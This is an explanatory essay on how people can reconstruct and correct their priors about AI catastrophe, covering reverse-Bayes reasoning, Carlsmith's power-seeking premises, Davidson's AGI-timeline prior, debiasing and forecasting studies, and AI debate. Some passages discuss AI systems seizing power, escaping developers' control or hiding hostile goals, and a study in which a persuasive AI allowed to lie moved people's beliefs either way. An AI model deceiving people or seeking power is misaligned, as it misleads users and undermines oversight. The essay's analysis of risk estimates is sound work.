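Someone who never wrote their forecasts down can still try to reconstruct a prior. Statisticians and forecasters have devised several procedures that help, but most of them give a person's current estimate. To recover an earlier prior, the person has to divide out the evidence they have already counted. Suppose Nora, a hypothetical forecaster, is now at 10% and thinks that everything she has learned since 2022 has a combined likelihood ratio of 10. Dividing her current odds of 1 to 9 by 10 gives 1 to 90, so she should have been at about 1.1% in 2022. She can do this without remembering her old opinion, but she has to judge the evidence fairly.

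### Working backwards from imagined evidence

In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that Bayes' rule also works in reverse:

prior odds = posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

People can estimate a prior by working backward from the evidence that would change their mind. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) introduces this method with I. J. Good's example of extrasensory perception (ESP). Few people could say what probability they give to ESP, but they may find it easier to say how many random digits someone would have to guess correctly in a row before they thought ESP more likely than not. An ordinary person guesses a digit correctly one time in ten, and Good assumed that a person with ESP always would, so each correct guess multiplies the odds of ESP by 10. Someone who would reach even odds after three correct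 guesses therefore has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and someone who would need 20 has prior odds of 1 to 10^20. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended the method for cases where a person's knowledge seems too vague to give any number.

Nora could imagine independent discoveries, each three times as probable if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't, and ask how many would bring her to even odds. For example, a laboratory might find hidden hostile goals in a system that millions of people already use. If she would need two such discoveries, her prior odds are 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. If she would need evidence 1,000 times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, her prior is about 0.1%.

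Nora has to know the likelihood ratio, though, and it is rarely as easy to work out for imagined evidence as it is for a row of digits. Most people who saw 20 correct guesses would suspect a trick. If there is one chance in a million that a trickster would produce this result, its likelihood ratio is at most a million, however many digits the person guesses. Someone who stayed unconvinced might therefore have a prior of nearly one in a million, far higher than 1 in 10^20. Similarly, a person who says that no laboratory result would make them fear AI may have an extremely low prior, or may just distrust laboratory results. Nora can check her own prior by imagining a very different kind of evidence, such as a large accident. If one exercise gives her a prior of 10% and the other gives 0.1%, she has misjudged at least one of the ratios or has no settled prior.

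Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' rule lets people cheat by picking whatever prior leads to the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues suggest that people compare the resulting prior with what they already know. This works better for a new drug, which can be compared with similar drugs, than for superintelligence.

### Breaking the question into steps

Someone who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe may be able to estimate the probability of each event that would have to happen first. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seize power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He counted this as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduced the value of the futures open to civilization.

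In 2023 a group of superforecasters answered the same questions, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
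| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

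Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so doubling any one of them doubles his overall estimate. If he had put the third step at 80%, the estimate would have been about 10%. When he tried low and high values for every step, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new figure, so readers can't tell which steps had changed.

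The table is most useful for showing where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They expected people to contain the damage, and gave the last three steps a combined 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Background assumptions about how institutions respond to danger seem to explain much of that second gap. The sixth step is different, since Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics.

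The usual objection is that long lists of steps push the estimate down, which Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* calculates that five steps at 90% each come to 59%, and at 80% each to about a third. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 80% will get a low total from a long enough list, whatever the evidence. People may also forget to assume the earlier steps are true when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, and further failures would be less surprising than they seem today. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He thought even that was probably too low, partly for this reason.

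The superforecasters' answers show some sign of the problem. Their steps multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate for all six was 1%. This is only suggestive, because the product of a group's median answers can differ from the median of its members' own products. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter. He points out that a short list can create its own bias by hiding how much has to happen.

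*AI Survival Stories* starts with four ways humanity could survive: scientific progress stalls, people ban dangerous AI, the systems' goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful systems. The philosopher Leonard Dung writes that this reverses the traditional method. The risk is still a product of probabilities, because catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 40% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 13%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 66%. Someone reluctant to be confident in any one story will therefore get a high estimate of risk, whereas the same reluctance gave a low one on Carlsmith's list. Doing the exercise both ways is an easy test of whether the format is producing the answer.

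### Starting from almost no information

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out a prior that sets aside most of the evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He asked what someone could reasonably believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The prior does not address how dangerous AGI would be.

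In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. If *p* is the chance of success in the first year and *n* is the number of failures so far, then

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Laplace's rule of succession is the case where *p* is one half. Davidson rejects that value because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and settled on a *p* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. After 64 failures, that gives

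1 / (300 + 64) ≈ 0.27%

for the next year, and about 4% for the period up to 2036. He also tried versions that count attempts by the amount of research or computing power, both of which had been growing quickly. Averaging the versions gave him 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

The calculation can show people that their estimates rest on different reasons than they think. With a *p* of 1/300, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that an estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from *p*. Someone who gave such an estimate in 2020 and cited the failures was therefore relying mainly on an initial belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, though few would have recognized that as their view.

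Davidson's forecasts now look low. For example, he gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, while in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put that chance at about 80%. The formula counts every year without AGI as another failure, so over the six years to the end of 2026, its chance for the following year will have fallen from 1/364 to 1/370. During those years, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and began solving famous open problems.

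Davidson described this limitation at the time. He left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI and meant people to add it afterward, so his figure can be a baseline for measuring that evidence. Someone who accepted 8% in 2021 and now thinks AGI by 2036 is 80% likely has in effect given the news since then a likelihood ratio of about 46. They can then ask whether the news was that informative.

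The greater weakness is *p* itself, which affects the answer more than any other input and comes from loose comparisons. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide by the research group Epoch AI, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability to. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, because they are just a way to spread probability over future years, and another way would give similar results from similar inputs. This is a good answer to the objection about trials, but choosing the inputs still requires judgment.

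The formula would be even less informative about catastrophe. Someone who thought AI had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year after ChatGPT's release would, after four years without a catastrophe, put the chance for the next year at one in 1,004.

### Comparing reference classes

Davidson chose *p* by listing several reference classes, working out the value each implied, and weighting the classes by relevance. For example, if researchers solved a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, that class would give a *p* of about 1/61. If inventions that transform work came less than once a century, that class would give a *p* below 1/100.

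Nora can do the same for AI risk with Alexander's two classes, major inventions and more intelligent human species. Laplace's rule gives about 1% for the first and about 93% for the second. Her estimate then depends on how much she thinks AI resembles each.

| Weight on inventions | Weight on rival species | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 29% |

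The estimate is always close to the probability given to the rival-species comparison. If Nora has been saying 10%, she may find that she has been giving about a one-in-ten chance that this comparison is the right one. She can then examine that background assumption, for instance by asking whether an AI's goals would conflict with ours the way competing species' interests did.

She may not need to settle the weights before making a decision. Suppose a rule requiring safety tests costs 1 unit and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. The rule is worth its cost if

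estimate × 0.1 × 10,000 > 1

which is true for any estimate above 0.1%. All three rows of the table support it. A pause in AI development that costs 500 units and would halve the risk is worthwhile only above 10%. The first row opposes the pause, the last supports it, and the middle row is almost exactly at the threshold. Nora's weights matter for the pause but not for the tests.

Statisticians use a similar method to work out how skeptical someone would have to be to reject a result. Held and colleagues discuss seven trials of steroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19, which together found that the odds of death fell by about a third. By their figures, a doctor would remain unconvinced only if they had been at least 95% sure beforehand that steroids change those odds by no more than about 13%. Doctors less skeptical than that can agree about the steroids even if their priors differ.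 *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) describes a way to find a prior skeptical enough to make an original result unconvincing, and then check that prior against a second study.

The main difficulty with reference classes is choosing them. Davidson used his four because he could get numbers from them, but didn't claim they were the most relevant to AGI. He thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. People can also dispute the thresholds for decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, so no estimate, however high, would justify the pause to anyone who agrees with them.

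### Writing down forecasts before the evidence arrives

Nora can also test her estimate against her expectations about future events. Say she is at 10%. She picks an event, such as a government confirming before 2028 that an AI system has escaped its developers' control for at least a month. She gives this a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 30%. She adds that if nothing of the kind happened, she would stay at 10%. These answers conflict, because

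0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Either her present estimate should be 14%, or an uneventful period should lower it to 5%, or she has overstated how much the event would alarm her. Working out which of the three to change tells her more about what she believes than the original 10% did. (The debate study calculated the value of cruxes from the same kind of numbers.)

Writing the answers down also limits how freely she can reinterpret the event later. Carlsmith's experience with the superforecasters shows why this is useful. Their overall estimate was 1%, well below his, but he lowered his own only somewhat. He said that their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much and that he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He acknowledged that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried, by an amount that depended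 on what he had expected, but he had not forecast the result beforehand.

How far the superforecasters' lower estimate should move him depends on how likely he had thought it was. Suppose he had been at 10% and would have gone to 18% if their estimate had been higher than his. If he had been 80% sure that it would be lower, the lower estimate should move him only to 8%. If he had thought the two results equally likely, it should move him to 2%. He believes he would have considered the lower result more likely, which is plausible, but no one can check.

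Real events seldom match the ones people wrote down. An AI system might escape for three weeks, or escape in the same month that a new law passes, and Nora would have to decide how much of her forecast still applies. A written forecast at least lets people see when they have misjudged what would change their minds, though they may follow it just to stay consistent when the evidence differs from what they imagined.

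### Separating ignorance from probability

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability combines which way the evidence leans with how much evidence there is. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the share of the die that you know has a star, 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is the share that could have a star, 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.
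- **Probability** could reasonably be 1/3, since one in three of the sides you have seen has a star.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how much they don't know. An estimate of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0 from someone who thinks they have all the relevant evidence, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 from someone who thinks they have almost none. The second person has only 0.1% belief in a catastrophe but finds it 99.7% plausible, because plausibility is belief plus ignorance.

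On this account, the skeptical and concerned groups in the debate study might even have agreed about the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagreed about the strength of the case against it. A skeptic at 0.1% could have assigned 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 against it and 0.5 to unknown, while a concerned participant at 25% could have assigned 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.0015 against it and 0.998 to unknown. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence for an outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers would show whether the groups differed in this way.

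The prior hasn't disappeared, however. To get from belief to a probability, you have to decide what the unseen sides are like:

probability = belief + ignorance × chance that an unseen side has a star

Lohn's figure of 1/3 depends on the assumption that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the seen ones. Someone who gives each unseen side a 50% chance of a star gets 42%, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 22%. The last term in the formula contains the person's prior about what they haven't seen. When an expert says that 99.6% of the relevant information is missing, that prior determines nearly the whole estimate. Lohn's three numbers are useful for showing how much an estimate depends on the prior, perhaps more useful than they are as a replacement for probability.

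People who have to act can't leave that term blank. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $2.50 if a star comes up, so it is worth taking only if the probability of a star is above 40%. Belief is below that figure and plausibility is above it, so those two numbers don't determine whether to take the bet. Someone who refuses it is acting as though stars are fairly uncommon on the unseen sides, whether or not they say so. Carlsmith likewise argues that our actions often "express 'bets' about" the future even when nobody has made a forecast. A government that waits for strong belief in catastrophe before acting and one that acts whenever catastrophe is plausible have both made a trade-off between the possible outcomes. Lohn accepts part of this, since he advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities too.

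Lohn's method also has trouble combining opinions. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and their combined plausibility is 100%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule puts both figures at 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. The ignorance figure still helps people decide what to do next. Someone who reports 99.6% ignorance has a good reason to pay for research, while someone who reports none has no reason to.

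### Whether these methods uncover a prior or create one

The evidence mostly suggests that these procedures don't simply reveal a definite prior that people already had. If they did, different procedures would give one person roughly the same number, and so would the same procedure on different days. Carlsmith, who thought about his question in far more depth than most people will, reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The public's answers can vary far more when only the format changes.

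For example, a forecaster who blogs about AI risk wrote *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, which assigns probabilities to eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", at least one of which must be true for AI not to cause doom. The sequel is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*. Some of the individual probabilities had changed, including the one for AGI not coming soon, which fell from 15% to 5%, but that change alone raises the total by only about an eighth. By the forecaster's own account, most of the sixfold increase came from marking down the step-by-step result, now 42.22%, less heavily than before. This was a decision about method, so the estimates are less like measurements than their two decimal places suggest.

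Davidson acknowledges that when building his prior, he sometimes judged his inputs by whether the resulting forecast seemed reasonable, and adjusted them until the inputs and the forecast fit together. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It is a sensible way to form an opinion, but the process of adjustment partly determines the final figure. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that degrees of belief only have to be consistent with each other. A person could make all of their numbers consistent at 1% or at 50%.

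Tools for the public can influence people before they answer anything. Doom or Bloom, a website where visitors map their own views on the future of AI, first shows where Yudkowsky, LeCun and dozens of other public figures stand. This might lead visitors to place themselves near someone they admire.

The procedures seem better at uncovering background assumptions than at uncovering numbers. Nora may not have had a definite probability in mind before she began, but she probably already thought that AI was more like a new species than a new engine, or that governments respond to disasters too late. Carlsmith's total was unstable, but he disagreed with the superforecasters mostly on the later steps, where we would expect a difference in outlook to appear. A newly created number can also be useful, because the person who gave it can date it, give reasons for it and compare it with later events.

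Researchers could test how much of a prior each procedure creates, rather than reveals, by having the same people work backwards from imagined evidence one month and go through a list of steps the next, without seeing their earlier answers. Someone who answered 5% and then 7% probably had a prior all along. If someone answered 5% and then 0.01%, researchers could ask which assumptions the person used the first time and left out the second.

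## Whether training and debate correct priors

Once people have written down a prior and the assumptions behind it, they can try to correct them. Psychologists have tested several ways to help, but they have measured different kinds of success. Correction might mean better calibration, so that events someone gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. It might instead mean less sensitivity to irrelevant influences, such as the answer buttons on a survey, or closer agreement with other people who have the same evidence.

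People can come to agree, or learn to resist a bias, without their estimates becoming more accurate. Maya and Leo, the twins whose friends pulled their estimates of AI risk to 50% and 1%, could split the difference to stop arguing, and they would then agree without having learned anything about AI. Nora, the forecaster at 10%, could train herself to ignore the last figure she heard, and her estimate could still be far too high or too low.

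Good calibration is also possible without much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the others, and it rains exactly that often. She is just as well calibrated, but she can also tell wet days from dry ones, a skill that statisticians call resolution. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, reflects both:

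Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability of the events

On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), the first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.42 = 0.42, and the second scores 0 − 0.16 + 0.42 = 0.26.

Researchers can calculate such scores only once they know the outcome. For estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, they can test whether a method makes people's estimates more stable or more alike, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

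### Considering the opposite

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same studies and moved further apart in their views. Two of the three researchers later looked for a remedy. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from failing to think about possibilities that conflict with a person's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people read new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so that instruction gives them nothing new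 to do.

A person with a low p(doom) could consider the opposite by asking whether an alarming paper's methods would have seemed as weak if it had reached a reassuring conclusion. But Bayes' rule justifies some extra suspicion of a surprising result. Considering the opposite helps only if the person was more suspicious than their prior justified, and that is hard to measure.

Psychologists later tested the strategy in a preregistered experiment and found little evidence that it worked. It did not clearly stop people from choosing information they agreed with, or from rating evidence more highly when it suited them.

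The strategy has also had some success against anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. Listing reasons why 5% might be wrong should likewise reduce the influence of a survey that mentions "5%" as an example, though the respondent's estimate could still be badly calibrated.

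### A game that teaches people about bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of training for an American intelligence research agency. One was a 30-minute video that explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The other was a computer game, lasting about an hour, in which players searched for a missing neighbor, made decisions prone to the same biases, and received feedback on their mistakes. The first experiment, with 243 people, covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character instead of their circumstances. The second, with 238 people, covered three other biases, including anchoring.

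| Fall in overall bias score | Immediately | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The videos were better than the games at teaching people to recognize biases, at least immediately afterward, but the games generally did more to reduce them. Practice and feedback may matter more than knowing what a bias is called. The experiments had no untrained group, so people may have improved partly because they took similar tests more than once. A better score on the bias blind spot shows only that people rate themselves as more like everyone else, not that they reason better.

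Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game affected a decision outside the laboratory. They offered it to business students at HEC Paris, who also worked through a case in class without knowing that the two were connected. In the case, modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, students decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The potential winnings favor racing, but students who compare two graphs can see that the engine is almost certain to fail.

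Among students who had not yet been trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this as a 19% reduction, which matches the percentages, but the original abstract gave 29%. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, though they may have thought of their arguments only after deciding.

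Whether a student counted as trained depended on when their session took place, so the comparison could have been skewed if better decision makers signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 94 students whose sessions fell within three days of the case, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

A harder problem is that the study used only one case, in which withdrawing was the right answer. Training that only made people more cautious would have looked like an improvement, but would have led to mistakes in a case where the team should race. The trained students were less confident, and although their lower confidence did not explain the result, greater caution could still explain it, because people can become more cautious without becoming less confident. It would be just as hard to tell whether a course that lowered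 or raised everyone's p(doom) had improved their judgment.

### Forecasting training

Forecasting tournaments reduce this ambiguity by asking about many events, some of which happen and some of which don't. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments inside a tournament with 199 questions about world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. The most effective training was a course of about 45 minutes on probability, which taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

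| First year | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.33 | 0.30 |

(These are average Brier scores for the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower is better.)

The course reduced forecasters' scores by about a tenth, and teamwork reduced them further. Training improved both calibration and resolution, so people did not just become more cautious. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, the superforecasters, into their own teams. These teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary trained teams, though much of that difference must come from selecting the best people.

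This is stronger evidence of correction than the racing case, because the researchers assigned training at random and scored the forecasts against many real events. But the course taught people to find a reference class, and that advice doesn't resolve the disagreement over whether AI belongs with major inventions or with more intelligent species.

One question from the tournament shows how little a single event reveals about skill. The question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a deadly confrontation. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Judged on this question alone, training would have seemed to do harm, because teams with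 training scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

### Explaining how a policy works

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) asked 198 Americans how well they understood policies such as a flat tax or a market in carbon emissions. They then had to explain, step by step, how two of the policies would work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

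Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among those who gave their opinion both before and after explaining the policy, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their opinion instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate.

FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists two, and neither reproduced the change in opinions. Crawford and Ruscio's participants (2021) lowered their opinion of their own understanding, but their political positions stayed as extreme as before. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found more extreme positions among those who explained their understanding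 of a policy.

Moderation would be a strange goal for estimates of AI risk anyway, because it would raise an estimate of 0.1% and lower one of 90%, whichever was closer to the truth. Explaining is more useful as a way for people to test their own understanding. Someone who tries to explain exactly how an AI would escape control, or how a company would stop it, may discover gaps they had not noticed. The replications suggest that this is unlikely to change their estimate.

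### Conversations with a persuasive AI

Many psychologists have argued that people believe conspiracy theories to meet a need for certainty or control, which would make believers very hard to persuade with facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because they did not address each person's own reasons. They had 2,190 believers describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discuss it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to change their minds. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

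On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The change had not faded two months later. It was smaller, about six points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

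This is good evidence that some beliefs persist because nobody has answered the particular reasons behind them. Someone whose prior about AI seems immovable may likewise have an objection that their opponents have never addressed. Tone may matter as well. *Confronting core issues* describes an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote arguments against people's most important political positions. Only contentious and vitriolic arguments pushed people further into those positions.

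But these conversations made people more accurate only because the researchers had the AI argue against theories that were mostly false or unsupported. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI substantially changed average belief in both directions, and the researchers did not find that debunking was consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Debunking did produce more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

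A persuasive AI could probably raise or lower people's p(doom) in the same way, and they might feel better informed either way. Requiring the AI to tell the truth would protect them less than it does with conspiracy theories, because both sides of the argument about AI risk have plenty of true statements to choose from, and the AI could still mislead by what it left out. The companies that build these systems also have a stake in what people conclude about the risk.

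*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of AI and examines theories about events that were still developing. The facts about such events are less settled, so an AI that argues confidently is more likely to be wrong.

### Debate between two AI advisers

Adding an opponent is one protection against a one-sided adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones to judge whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and answered the person's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, and that side was correct about half the time.

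| Correct judgments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical beliefs, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The benefits reported in the abstract, 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for skeptics, are relative to the single adviser. The difference for skeptics could have been due to chance. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, though they remained overconfident.

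When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one gave it up in about half of the sessions. An equally persuasive adviser on the other side gives people a chance to notice what the first has left out.

Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, and the AI advisers could cite those papers. No such papers exist to settle a debate over whether superintelligence would kill everyone. The judge would have to decide which analogy is better or how far to trust a long theoretical argument, and might rely on the background assumptions that the debate was meant to test. Researchers could first try the method on AI questions that will be answered within months, such as whether a new safety technique will work on the next generation of models.

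### Stating the other side's case and looking for cruxes

Rationalists and others often recommend two practices that have much less experimental support. One is the ideological Turing test, named by the economist Bryan Caplan, in which a person tries to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it can't tell the author from one of their own. The other is double crux, in which two people look together for a question whose answer would change both of their minds.

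Someone who fails an ideological Turing test has probably not understood why anyone holds the view they were asked to state. Passing is weaker evidence of understanding, because the person may have learned which phrases the other side uses or had a language model write the answer. People can also understand a view without accepting it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, the two sides could summarize each other's main arguments fairly well, but their estimates hardly changed.

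Looking for cruxes has worked better where the two sides could then run an experiment. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between psychologists over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted each side's claims from its writings, organized them and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and ran two preregistered studies. Participants overestimated more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority where the participants lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence about the key hypotheses.

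The study did not compare this process with an ordinary collaboration, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. The experiments may have mattered most. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, reports a collaboration between researchers who disagreed about whether reminders to think about accuracy work on American conservatives. They could test this with data from 21 existing experiments with 27,828 participants. People who disagree about AI risk may find the question their disagreement depends on and then have to wait years for the answer.

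Two people can also choose a bad crux. Suppose Maya and Leo agree to both adopt an estimate of 5% if an AI passes a particular safety test. If dangerous systems would pass it as often as safe ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the danger, but Maya and Leo would still end up agreeing because of it.

### Feedback on a question without an answer

In most of these successes, somebody knew the answer or soon would. The racing case had a correct decision, and scientists had checked the claims about COVID-19. Questions in the forecasting tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could see their scores. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues note that weather forecasters, bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are all well calibrated, also get clear, repeated feedback.

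Skill gained this way may not carry over to other questions. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. They add that whether people can become experts in a field seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the outcome occurs, and how many factors affect it. An AI catastrophe is about the hardest kind of event to learn to forecast, because it would happen at most once and depend on a great many factors.

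People can still get partial feedback by forecasting events related to the danger. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents tournaments as a way to test opposing views on equal terms. Some bad habits become easier to detect as people make more of these forecasts. Suppose Nora gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated AI accidents over the next two years, and none happens. If 10% had been right each time, the chance of no accidents would have been about 0.5%. If 2% had been right, it would have been about 36%, so the result favors 2% over 10% by about 71 to 1. Nora would have good reason to lower her forecasts of similar accidents.

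The same 50 quiet outcomes would provide much less evidence about the estimates of someone who gave each accident a 0.1% chance, favoring 0.1% over 1% by only about 1.6 to 1. This kind of feedback can therefore correct Nora's exaggerated fears of ordinary accidents sooner than it can confirm someone's very low estimates. Real AI accidents are also related, because many would involve the same models or companies, so 50 of them provide less evidence than 50 independent events.

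Some background assumptions get more feedback than others. People who think AI progress will be slow can check their forecasts every few months. Beliefs about how governments and companies react to accidents take longer to test, but each accident provides some evidence. Laboratory tests show how today's models behave, although people disagree about what the results mean. These checks can improve parts of an estimate of AI risk without making the whole accurate. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk.

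The hardest assumption to test is that evidence from today's AI applies to systems much more capable than people. Researchers can test a small version of it by predicting, each time a company develops a new model, which safety results from the previous model will still hold. A long run of correct predictions would be a reason to trust the same reasoning about the next model, but it would not remove Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that the decisive test can happen only once.
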